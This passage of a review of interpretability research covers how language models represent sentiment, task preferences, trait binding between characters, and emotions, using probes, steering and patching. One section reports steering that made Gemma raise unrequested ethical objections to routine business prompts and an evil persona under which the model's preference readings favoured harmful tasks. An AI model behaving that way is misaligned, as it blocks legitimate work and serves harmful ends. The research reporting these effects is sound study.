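The models in the study are small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, and the largest models have about seven billion parameters. Later work on other models supports the idea that punctuation stores context. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well earlier text could be reconstructed from the activation at a single token in OPT, Phi and Llama models. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and nouns were among the worst tokens for it. If names behave like other nouns, a comma may be a better place than "Sam" to look for what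 the model retains about the dog. But the activation at a name could still hold a single number for good or bad, even if the wording of the passage can't be recovered from it.

### Whose sentiment is it?

The model uses the sentiment represented at commas. Removing it lowers accuracy on real reviews, and the control with random directions rules out the simplest objection, that removing any direction would do the same. Sentiment can also be read at commas, though the evidence for this is less direct, since it comes from a direction fitted on adjectives that also matters at tokens that are not adjectives.

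The researchers describe the content of a comma as a summary, and it does draw on the phrase before it, but they did not test whether it combines positive and negative evidence. A review that praises the acting and then criticizes the plot could test this. If commas combine evidence, the sentiment reading at successive commas should rise after the praise, then fall by less than it would without the praise. The evidence for persistence covers 22 tokens, about a sentence and a half, which is far shorter than a page of unrelated text.

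Sentiment stored at a comma may not be tied to a particular person. After "Sam kicked the dog," the comma could encode that something bad happened without recording who did it. The model could still answer questions about Sam by finding the comma nearest to Sam's name, as it seems to do for Jack. That would be enough for many purposes, but the evaluation would be attached to the clause, and the model would link it to Sam only while looking it up. "Sam kicked the dog that Dana had rescued," has one final comma for two people who deserve opposite judgments, so a single sentiment stored there could not fit both.

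The results at names suggest a plausible way for a clause's sentiment to reach the right person. To show that the sentiment stays with that person, researchers would have to intervene only at a later mention of "Sam" and find that this changes the model's judgment of Sam but not of Dana.

### Positive and negative content in newer models

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that newer models have a shared sentiment direction, but also shows that it leaves much out. The study used 221 events, each written with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between the representations of good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction across tones and audiences, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95.

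But for individual pairs, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference. Removing it left 83 to 91 percent of the length, since the square root of 0.83 is about 0.91. Part of what remained reflected tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the leftover tone components, its writing changed tone but kept the requested sentiment in 98.7 percent of outputs. So a large remainder doesn't mean most of the sentiment survived the removal. But a probe trained on angry accusations might miss a judgment of Sam written in the style of a personnel file.

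The method used to find a sentiment direction also matters. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) built a good/bad axis from short emotional stories in 14 models. The axis matched human ratings well in all six sizes of Qwen3 but fell below the detection threshold in Pythia, the family in which Tigges and colleagues did most of their work. Pythia can evidently have a usable sentiment direction that this method does not detect.

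A direction that is good for reading sentiment may be a poor one to intervene on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three models, for sentiment and for truthfulness, and found that the best directions for reading differed from the best for steering in all six combinations of model and concept. If removing a probe's direction at "Sam" had no effect, the researcher might have removed the wrong direction.

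The size of the effect also depends on the control. Khan and colleagues found a modest effect on tweets and an even smaller one on film-review sentences. On the film reviews, the losses from removing their emotion directions were only 0.66 and 0.57 points greater than those from a random removal of matched size, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Tigges and colleagues used a less strict control that was not matched for size. Their 38-point loss is too large to dismiss for that reason, but a matched control would make it more convincing.

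Studies agree less about whether models process good and bad in the same place. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested three models with one to three billion parameters on sentences about events such as getting into a PhD programme, being turned down, or just receiving an email about it. Patching activations from the bad-news sentences into the neutral ones had the most effect 14 to 27 percent of the way through the layers. For good news, the effect peaked at 53 to 66 percent. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may simply be easy to recognise in early layers.

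The bad-news result needs checking. Venkatesh defines the peak as the largest change in a score that rises with positive sentiment. Bad news lowers that score, so the calculation would have picked out the wrong layers unless it ignored the sign. Steering with the bad-news direction also gave inconsistent results, and in Llama it pushed the output the opposite way.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) instead measured how easily individual emotion words can be read from each layer. It found that positive words were easier to read in early layers and negative words in late ones. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since a layer can affect the output without making an emotion word readable. These results are a reason to test all layers when probing "Sam", and to test praise as well as blame.

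### What a text expresses and what a model favours

A furious review of a blender is a negative text, but a model might still readily choose the task of summarising it. A sentiment direction measures the sentiment of the text, not how favourable the task is to the model.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for this second kind of evaluation in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and gave every task a score μ that best explained the choices. An earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

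P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Two tasks with equal scores are each chosen half the time, and a task that scores one point higher than the other is chosen 84 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict these scores from activations at the end of a single task's description. They call the resulting direction the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. But the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a task was about mathematics, if the model preferred mathematical tasks. So they kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences.

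In one test, researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

In another experiment, the researchers compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. By default, Gemma's preference-vector readings were 4.52 points lower for the harmful tasks, but they were 1.15 points higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The gap did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, which the researchers used to check what the wording alone could explain. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse. The preference vector therefore seems to reflect what is favourable to whichever character the model is playing, at least in Gemma.

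Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As they raised the steering strength from its most negative value to its most positive, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was undecided. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer, since steering worked best at layer 23 and the probe generalised best at layer 32. The researchers found no comparable effect in Qwen with the methods they tried.

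The effect also depended on which words the researchers steered. In long business prompts with nothing improper in them, Gemma raised ethical concerns 49 percent of the time when they subtracted the vector from one routine detail, compared with 2 percent when they subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length. An evaluation placed on particular tokens can therefore change how the model treats that part of the text, although here the researchers placed it themselves.

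These experiments all concern tasks, and none tested descriptions of people, such as someone applying for a job or kicking a dog. The vector's readings at a person's name would also be hard to interpret, because it gives higher readings to true statements than to false ones. A low reading after "Dana said that Sam kicked the dog" might mean that the event is bad or that the claim is doubtful.

The evil persona could help distinguish the two kinds of evaluation when they apply to people. Under that persona, a sentiment probe on "Sam" should still give a negative reading, because the text describes cruelty. If the preference vector gave a positive reading on the same token, the model would be representing Sam both as cruel and as someone its character would favour.

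## Traits of several characters held apart in one text

A model can judge Sam and not Dana for the kick only if it links each property to the right person. Researchers call this binding. Most studies of binding use neutral properties, such as where people live or what they drink, so they can show whether a model keeps people's properties separate but not whether it judges those people.

### Identifiers for owners and properties

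Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave an early account of how models keep characters' traits apart, which later work has built on and revised. Their models were given a text saying that one person lived in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then answered which city each lived in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks the first person and country with one abstract identifier and the second pair with another, and answers a question about either person by retrieving the country with the matching identifier.

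They also proposed that the model simply adds the identifier to the rest of the activation. For a property a with identifier k,

activation = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the property and b(k) the identifier. Subtracting the average activation of the first country from that of the second, over many texts, gives an estimate of b(2) − b(1), because the particular countries average out. If the account is right, adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should make the two countries change owners.

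In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from 99 percent to 0 on questions about the first person, and from 100 percent to 3 on questions about the second. When the researchers also swapped the identifiers on the people, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97 and 99 percent. Random vectors had almost no effect.

The same operation on "Dana is kind. Sam is cruel." should make the model call Dana cruel, even though the text is unchanged. But the model would still represent "cruel" at that word, and Sam's name would hold only a matching identifier. With this kind of binding, a model can answer questions about Sam correctly without storing any judgment on the name.

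Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such identifiers come from. They trained small networks from scratch on strings of arbitrary tokens that followed patterns like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Swapping the identifiers reversed the answer every time if the training data used tokens freely in different roles, but only 44 percent of the time if each token always had the same role. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the figure was 23 percent. A plain network without attention also reached 100 percent, so varied data seems to matter more than the transformer design. Ordinary text combines names and adjectives in many different ways, which makes it good training data for developing binding identifiers, although nobody has repeated this experiment on a large model's training data.

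### Order, names and grids

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the identifiers contain the order in which entities appear, encoded in a small set of directions in the model's activations. Changing an activation along these directions made the model pair an entity with a different property.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, showed how models use order to keep two characters' beliefs apart. In their stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the model then has to answer a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance and copies the numbers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model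 uses the same numbers to find that word.

Their clearest evidence comes from patching Llama-3-70B at the last token before the answer. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. They replaced the activation at that token with one from another story, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. At any layer from 34 to 52, this patch made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied activation therefore contained the drink's position in the order of mention, and the model had not yet looked up the drink itself. From layer 56 onwards, the same patch produced "tea".

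Order works less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* used lists of twenty pairs, such as people and the foods they love, and found that position alone explained about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list. Models also found the answer by using the name in the question, or by using a direct pointer to the answer's token. A simulation that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. One based only on exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all answers as equally likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the order and name signals separately, in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.

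When a model made an error because of position, its answer tended to come from a nearby pair. A model that makes this error about Sam in a long list of applicants is therefore more likely to give Sam the record of an applicant one or two places away than that of someone at the far end. This retrieval error would look as if the model were judging Sam by the applicants listed nearby.

Each person in a text can also have several properties, which a single number per person can't keep apart. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports a grid-like structure in the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. One direction encodes which person a word belongs to, and another encodes the relation that connects them, such as "born in" or "lives in". Moving an activation along the relation direction lowered the model's score for the original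 answer and raised its score for the answer in the next cell. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions also lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions made little or no difference.

Dai and colleagues then tested their method against a stereotype. A text might say that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and then that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Their probe identified the right person from the activation at "female" 94 percent of the time when the text contradicted the stereotype and 95 percent when it agreed. So the binding in the activations followed the text, regardless of the associations the model had learned in training. However, the probe only read the activations, so the result doesn't show that the model would answer questions about the CEO equally well. The texts were also synthetic, and Dai and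 colleagues did not investigate what determines which people in a text get a place in the grid.

### Eight characters and a probe with several slots

These accounts all concern how a model retrieves a property. In a study from April 2026, Bogdan and Lindsey instead examined whether the tokens that describe one character also contain information about the others.

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Each description was four sentences long and implied one of fifteen traits through behaviour, without naming it. For instance, a character might "wake at dawn without alarms". The descriptions are similar to the material in the human experiments on spontaneous trait inference, and the prompts did not need to include questions about what anyone was like. The researchers recorded the activation at each of the 32 full stops.

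Probing at full stops makes sense because models represent much of a text's sentiment at punctuation, but the study didn't test whether the trait can be read from a later mention of the character's name. Nearly all fifteen traits were also favourable, so a probe could succeed by telling one good quality from another without detecting any judgment of good or bad.

An ordinary probe would look for one trait at each full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to know about every character mentioned so far, so they trained a probe with several "slots". Each slot is a linear classifier that reads a trait from an activation, and the probe uses the same few classifiers throughout the text. It also learns how much to rely on each slot, depending on the full stop and on which character the question is about. With K slots, the idea can be written as

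score(x) = r₁f₁(x, h) + r₂f₂(x, h) + … + r_K f_K(x, h)

Here h is the activation at the full stop, f₁(x, h) is the first slot's reading for trait x, and r₁ is the weight on that slot. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Alice's description comes just before Bob's and the activation is from a full stop in Bob's. The first slot gives "organized" a reading of 0.1, and the second gives 0.8. For a question about Bob, the weights might be 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 0.095 + 0.04 = 0.135. For a question about Alice, they might be 0.05 and 0.95, for a score of 0.005 + 0.76 = 0.765. The same activation then indicates that Alice is organized and that Bob probably isn't.

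After training, one slot read the trait of the character being described, and another read the trait of the character just before. The weights of these two classifiers correlated at only .11, so the model represents "this character is organized" and "the previous character was organized" in nearly unrelated directions. Traits of characters further back were much harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained readable throughout.

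The table gives the percentage of correct trait readings, averaged over all the full stops and all the characters mentioned up to that point.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

These figures look low because most of the questions concern characters from further back. After each of the eight descriptions, a question can concern any character described so far, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 combinations. A probe that always read the current character correctly and guessed among fifteen equally common traits for the others would score about 27 percent. One that also read the previous character correctly would score about 46 percent. The actual scores with one and two slots are slightly higher, so the probe seems to have read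 both characters very well.

Using the same probes across the text could have created the pattern artificially, so Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate probe for every combination of full stop and character. Overall accuracy fell to 50.3 percent because each probe had less data to learn from, but the pattern was broadly the same.

The low correlation helps a study of Sam. A probe trained to detect a cruel person from that person's own tokens should respond only weakly to the copy on the next person's tokens, since the copy lies in another direction. A probe trained on both could confuse the two characters, and so could a researcher who finds a direction and then has to name it. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the usual way of labelling directions, by looking at the text where they are most active, could mistake a feature of the previous character for one of the current character.

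### Comparing neighbours and recalling facts

The copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens might have no effect. To find out, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments that changed the activations. They used a simpler text than the probe study, a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Because the traits were stated outright, the results may not carry over fully to traits that a model has to infer from behaviour. However, the patching experiments covered all four tokens of a sentence, including the name.

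The researchers first asked the model who came after Alice in a list where the answer was Bob. A second version of the list swapped Alice and Carol, so David came after Alice. The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first, leaving those for Alice's and Carol's sentences unchanged. The model's answer shifted from "Bob" towards "David", so it was using information about the previous character in the copied activations.

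Attention uses two sets of numbers at each token: keys, which determine whether a later token attends to it, and values, which determine what the later token receives. Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values. This fits the idea that the model looks for a token marked "the previous character was Alice" and then reads the name there. In this case, though, it uses the copy of Alice's identity, not the copy of her trait.

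The experiment on conflicting traits tested the trait itself. The model had to say whether any two adjacent characters had opposite traits, and the original lists contained no such pair. From 1,000 other lists, the researchers calculated v(x), the average activation at a trait word when the previous character had trait x. At Bob's trait word they then added

0.1 × [v(uncool) − v(tall)]

which should make it look as if the character before cool Bob was uncool instead of tall. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely to. Patching would not have worked here, because an activation from a list with a real conflict might already contain the conclusion that there was one.

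The steering worked when it changed the input to the small neural network that processes each token separately, but not when it changed the keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare Alice with Bob while it processes Bob's sentence, and to pass on only the result. Steering Alice's trait word was less informative because steering in either direction made "yes" more likely, probably just by disrupting the model.

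The other two experiments tested simple recall. In one, the question was whether the list included anyone tall. Alice was tall in one version of the list and funny in the other. Copying Alice's sentence from the "tall" version into the "funny" version made the model more likely to answer "yes". Copying Bob's sentence, which also contained a readable trace of Alice's height, had almost no effect.

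In the other, the model had to complete a sentence naming the tall character. The two versions of the list swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the name the model gave, but patching the sentences after theirs did not. The researchers also mention that steering along the previous-character directions had no effect when the model recited the whole list.

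Qwen3-32B thus uses the copied information to compare neighbours and work out their order, but not to recall who has which trait. Part of this difference might come from when the question appeared. In the conflict experiment it came before the list, so the model could check for opposites while processing the list, whereas in the recall experiments it came afterwards. Placing a recall question before the list would test whether the model can then use the copy for recall.

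### Other information that models hold and don't use

A probe can find the correct answer in a model that is about to give a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to choose between competing values and picked the wrong one. On one set of these errors, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Likewise, if a model rates Sam highly for the job, a probe might still find the kick well represented in it.

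*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the two kinds of information directly. It broke activations into many features and ranked them once by how closely they matched a probe's weights and once by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on seemed to have little influence on the choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes a similar gap in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

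A model can also hold the same information in two places but use only one. Tang and colleagues found this when they gave models instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." Probes on the activation at "jar" could detect that the jar had been removed, and probes on the activation at the box number detected it more accurately. Erasing this information at the box number did not change CodeLlama-13B's output about the box's contents, but erasing it at "jar" caused the output to include the jar again.

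This choice of location leads to mistakes, because a mark on "jar" records that the jar is gone but not which box it was removed from. Tang and colleagues predicted that a removal from one box would affect the others. They tested this with texts that put a hat in Box 3, followed by an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the hat 84 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49 percent.

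A correction about a person might go wrong in the same way. Suppose a text calls both Sam and Lee cruel, then retracts the claim about Sam. If the model attaches the retraction to the word "cruel", it might also apply to Lee, even though a probe on Sam's name would show that it had reached Sam. Nobody seems to have tested this with traits, but the experiment would be easy to run.

### Two people who share a word

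In all of Bogdan and Lindsey's lists, each character has a separate sentence. Ordinary prose often describes two people in one sentence, and the researchers expected this to lead a model to store two bindings on the same token. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a statement about what one person prepares or consumes. Because a transformer can't look ahead, "food" is the first token at which it can link either person to the food.

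Most of the models did badly on the 400 prompts. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and the much larger Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently and did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. Even a score of 75 percent would be unimpressive, since a model could reach it by storing one of the two bindings on each object and guessing the other.

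Two controls suggest that the shared word causes the errors. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has the same number of people and actions but lets the model store each fact on a different name.

It is not known how the best models keep the traits of several characters apart. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that they might compress each person and action into one combined representation, keep them in separate slots on the same token, or move one of the facts to the full stop's token. They tested only immediate answers. A model that reasons in writing first could restate the facts in separate sentences and avoid the problem.

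This matters for evaluations because "Sam kicked and Dana rescued the dog" has the same structure. A model that confuses who prepared the food with who consumed it could also blame Dana for the kick. A researcher who saw this would need to rule out a parsing error before concluding that the model's judgment of Sam had spread to Dana. If the blame disappears in the control sentences, where Sam and Dana each get their own sentence, the model had probably misread who did what.

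### Traits of the user and the assistant

Bogdan and Lindsey also turned the list into a conversation in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots for the current and previous character remained. Qwen3-32B also had a slot for characters the same speaker had described earlier, so a character introduced by the user could be read again at the user's next turn. Characters described by the user stayed slightly more readable in the following turn than those described by the assistant. The researchers think training may have taught the model to make its replies depend on what the user has just said.

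The user and the assistant then each described themselves in one turn. Their traits were about as readable as those of the other characters, and in the same slots. The researchers saw no special treatment of the user or the assistant in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B either. In these models, "I wake at dawn" seems to produce much the same kind of trait representation as "they wake at dawn", although research on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did find a distinction between the present speaker and the other one.

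The set-up may have hidden a difference between self-descriptions and descriptions of invented characters. The prompt introduced the exchange as a game in which players could describe either, so the model had little reason to take the self-descriptions as facts about a real user. The extra slots also varied between model families, and the clean pattern broke down when a single turn described several characters.

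### A neighbour's trait and a speaker's trait

The copied traits resemble spontaneous trait transference, since in both cases a trait becomes attached to the wrong person. But people who show transference judge the speaker as having more of that trait, while Qwen3-32B keeps the neighbour's trait in a separate direction and does not appear to treat it as Bob's own. Changing the trace of Alice's height on Bob's tokens did not affect whether the model reported a tall character in the list, as it should have if the model treated that height as Bob's.

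None of the four experiments directly measured what the model thinks of Bob. Studies of transference also rely on indirect measures, such as false recognition and trait ratings, which can detect associations too weak to change a factual answer. For a fairer comparison, researchers could have the model rate Bob's honesty after descriptions of an honest or dishonest Alice, then test whether removing the previous-character direction at Bob's tokens changes the rating.

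Bob also differs from a speaker because he comes next in the list but says nothing about Alice. He is more like the irrelevant second face in Todorov and Uleman's experiments. People attached the trait less strongly to that face than to the actor's, and the model's separate slots seem to have a similar effect.

The sentence "Dana said that Sam kicked the dog" is harder to fit into this scheme. Dana and Sam share a sentence, and Dana comes first, so neither is simply the current or the previous character when the model reaches "kicked". Probing the full stop could show whether the model stores the cruelty in a slot for Sam alone. Probing a later mention of "Dana" would show whether the model had also linked any of it to Dana.

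## Emotions assigned to characters and speakers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and investigated whose emotion the model represents at a given word. They probed later mentions of two people in the same text, looking for emotions rather than traits. When a text mentions a person again, the model seems to look up that person's emotion. The researchers found no convincing evidence of a label that stays active for that person throughout the text.

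### Directions without an owner

To make these directions, which they call emotion vectors, the researchers had Claude write paragraph-long stories about characters who felt a given emotion. The prompt banned the word for the emotion and its direct synonyms, so a nervous character might wipe sweaty palms on his jeans, but the story could not call him nervous. Claude wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m(e) is the average for emotion e and m is the average across all 171 emotions, the vector is

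v(e) = m(e) − m

They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The averages include every token after that point, whichever character it describes, so the vector for "angry" represents anger but not who is angry. A researcher has to infer whose anger it is from where in a text the vector is active, and even that can mislead. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in later layers, even on the user's own words. The user isn't frightened, so the reading must reflect the danger of the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors local because they represent the emotion most relevant to the current phrase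 or the words about to come.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. The vectors again varied mainly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Hollowell did not repeat the experiments on two people or two speakers. Unexpectedly, for 36 of the 171 vectors, the highest reading in 47,274 documents fell on the digit in a placeholder for a real name, such as "NAME_1". All 36 emotions, including embarrassment, outrage and gratitude, concern how people see or relate to one another.

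This could mean that the model attaches emotions to names, but Hollowell warns that the odd format of the placeholders may be the cause. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family even peak at the same digit in the same document. In a phrase like "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the name comes before the emotion, so a high reading on the name can only reflect earlier text or a prediction of what comes next.

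### Two people in different states

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the link between emotions and particular people with 16 scenarios. In each, two people feel different emotions, and a further statement refers to both people. A scenario of this kind might read, "Sam is furious but Dana is calm. Sam asked her for a lift."

At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onwards, as the words alone would explain. At a later reference to either person, the vector for that person's emotion had low activation in the early layers and higher activation in the later layers. Activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. In the example, the vector for calm should become more active in the later layers at "her", and the vector for fury should do so at the second "Sam".

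The passage's overall tone can't explain this, because the readings for the two people differ within the same passage. Nor can the word's meaning, since "her" could refer to anyone. The model has to work out who "her" is and use attention to bring the emotion over from the earlier sentence, which fits with the reading rising only in later layers. This is more direct evidence of a link to a person than the party stories about Carl and Jack gave for sentiment.

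The experiment used only sixteen scenarios, and each one names the emotions outright. If the text said only that Sam slammed the door, the model would have to infer the anger before it could attach it to anyone. The experiment also took measurements without intervening on the model. In a separate test, adding an emotion vector while the model completed "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely, so the vectors can affect what the model says about someone. But that prompt mentions only one person, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the emotion it retrieves at "her".

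### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active throughout everything the character says, whether or not the emotion is relevant at that moment. For example, a person who is furious about a parking ticket is usually still furious while discussing lunch, and such a representation would encode that fury during the lunch conversation too.

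The researchers built dialogues in which an opening description named a speaker's emotion, one of 15. How the speaker then behaved varied across five conditions. The researchers trained a single probe on the speaker's turns from all five conditions and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data. Chance accuracy was 0.067.

| Condition | What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed | Shows the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
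| Hidden | Shows a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Neutral topic | Talks about something unrelated | 0.39 |
| Story | Tells a story about characters with another emotion | 0.76 |
| Discussing others | Hides the emotion and talks about someone else's | 0.83 |

The researchers were not persuaded that the probe had found a lasting state, even though these figures look like strong evidence for one. When they ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents, even the highest readings were very low, and the passages that produced them had little recognisable emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

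The differences between the conditions give another reason for doubt. In four of them, a model wrote the speaker's words from instructions that specified the speaker's true emotion, so the wording may contain traces of it. In the neutral-topic condition, the researchers took emotionally neutral dialogues and generated only the opening description. Accuracy there was about half as high as in the other conditions but still almost six times chance, so some information from the description probably reached the speaker's later words. But the description named the emotion, and the probe might have detected that "angry" had come up earlier without detecting who was angry. Giving the emotion in the description to somebody who never speaks would help check this.

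The researchers also built a separate set of vectors from dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions. They concluded that these vectors represent the deflection of an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself. The vector for hidden anger was active when people denied being angry in situations where they might well be. In another test, the researchers described a man as afraid of someone who had threatened to kill him over a debt, then steered the model with the vector for hidden fear. The man denied being afraid, whereas a vector for his inner state should have made him sound more frightened.

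Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it in a way a linear probe can't read, or it may be implicit in the keys and values that the model caches for earlier tokens, so that attention can recall it when needed.

Experiments on other models make the second possibility plausible. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3-32B a conversation in which the assistant had a persona called Aura. They then edited the cached keys and values for the assistant's earlier words without changing the text. The model's answers to twelve new questions fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (an ordinary assistant) to 9 (Aura), so the model was using cached information about the persona and not just the text. However, a persona is much broader than an emotion, and the edit affected the assistant itself rather than a character in the text.

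In *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional states that a reader must infer from a few clues and that still matter after the topic changes. They used patching to find the attention heads that pick up such clues, then strengthened the model's attention to the words those heads already attended to most. Combined with an earlier method for directing attention, this raised Gemma 3's score on one emotion benchmark by 12.51 points. The earlier method may account for some of the gain, but the result fits the idea that a model can leave evidence of someone's emotion where it first appeared and retrieve it later.

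### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, the model has to track the emotions of at least two speakers, and each speaker's words may respond to the other's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then made four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion they were measuring and whose turn it was, and the four sets formed two pairs.

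| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" sets were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" sets. But a present-speaker vector was nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vector for the same emotion. So the model represents anger in one direction when the angry person is speaking and in a different direction when the other person is speaking, much as Qwen3-32B has separate slots for the traits of the current and previous characters. The relations between emotions were similar in both kinds of set, so fear, for example, should be close to anxiety in each.

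To test whether these representations are specific to the user and the assistant, the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and recomputed the vectors, once from the plain dialogue and once from the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. Both versions gave vectors very similar to the originals. The model therefore seems to use the same two representations for any pair of speakers, although the researchers can't rule out an assistant-specific one that they failed to find. All these dialogues had two speakers. If Lee joined Sam and Dana, there would be two "other speakers", and a single representation could not represent each one's emotions separately.

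The vectors made from stories resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones. This complicates tests of whether the model attributes to speakers what they describe in others, as in spontaneous trait transference. If Dana says that Sam is furious and then mentions Sam again, the anger vector may activate on Dana's words because the model has retrieved Sam's emotion. A researcher who averaged the readings over Dana's turn could conclude that the model represents Dana as angry.

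The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other person. When the researchers steered Claude with these vectors while it replied to a simple greeting, it apologised with the vector for an angry other speaker and told the user not to worry with the vector for a nervous one. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. The vector for the other speaker's nervousness was closest to those for "impatient" and "grumpy". The researchers caution that the dialogues may account for some of this, since the model that wrote them may have been more convincing when the two speakers' emotions suited each other.

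### Looking up an emotion or carrying a label

If Sam's name carried a permanent label, the emotion would appear at every later mention of Sam, even where it was irrelevant. With retrieval, it would appear only where the model retrieves it. The 16 scenarios alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because a label would also show up when the text mentions Sam again. The evidence for retrieval comes from the scenarios together with the failed search for a lasting state and the local behaviour of the vectors. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors temporarily represent a character's emotions, and may return to representing Claude's when the story ends.

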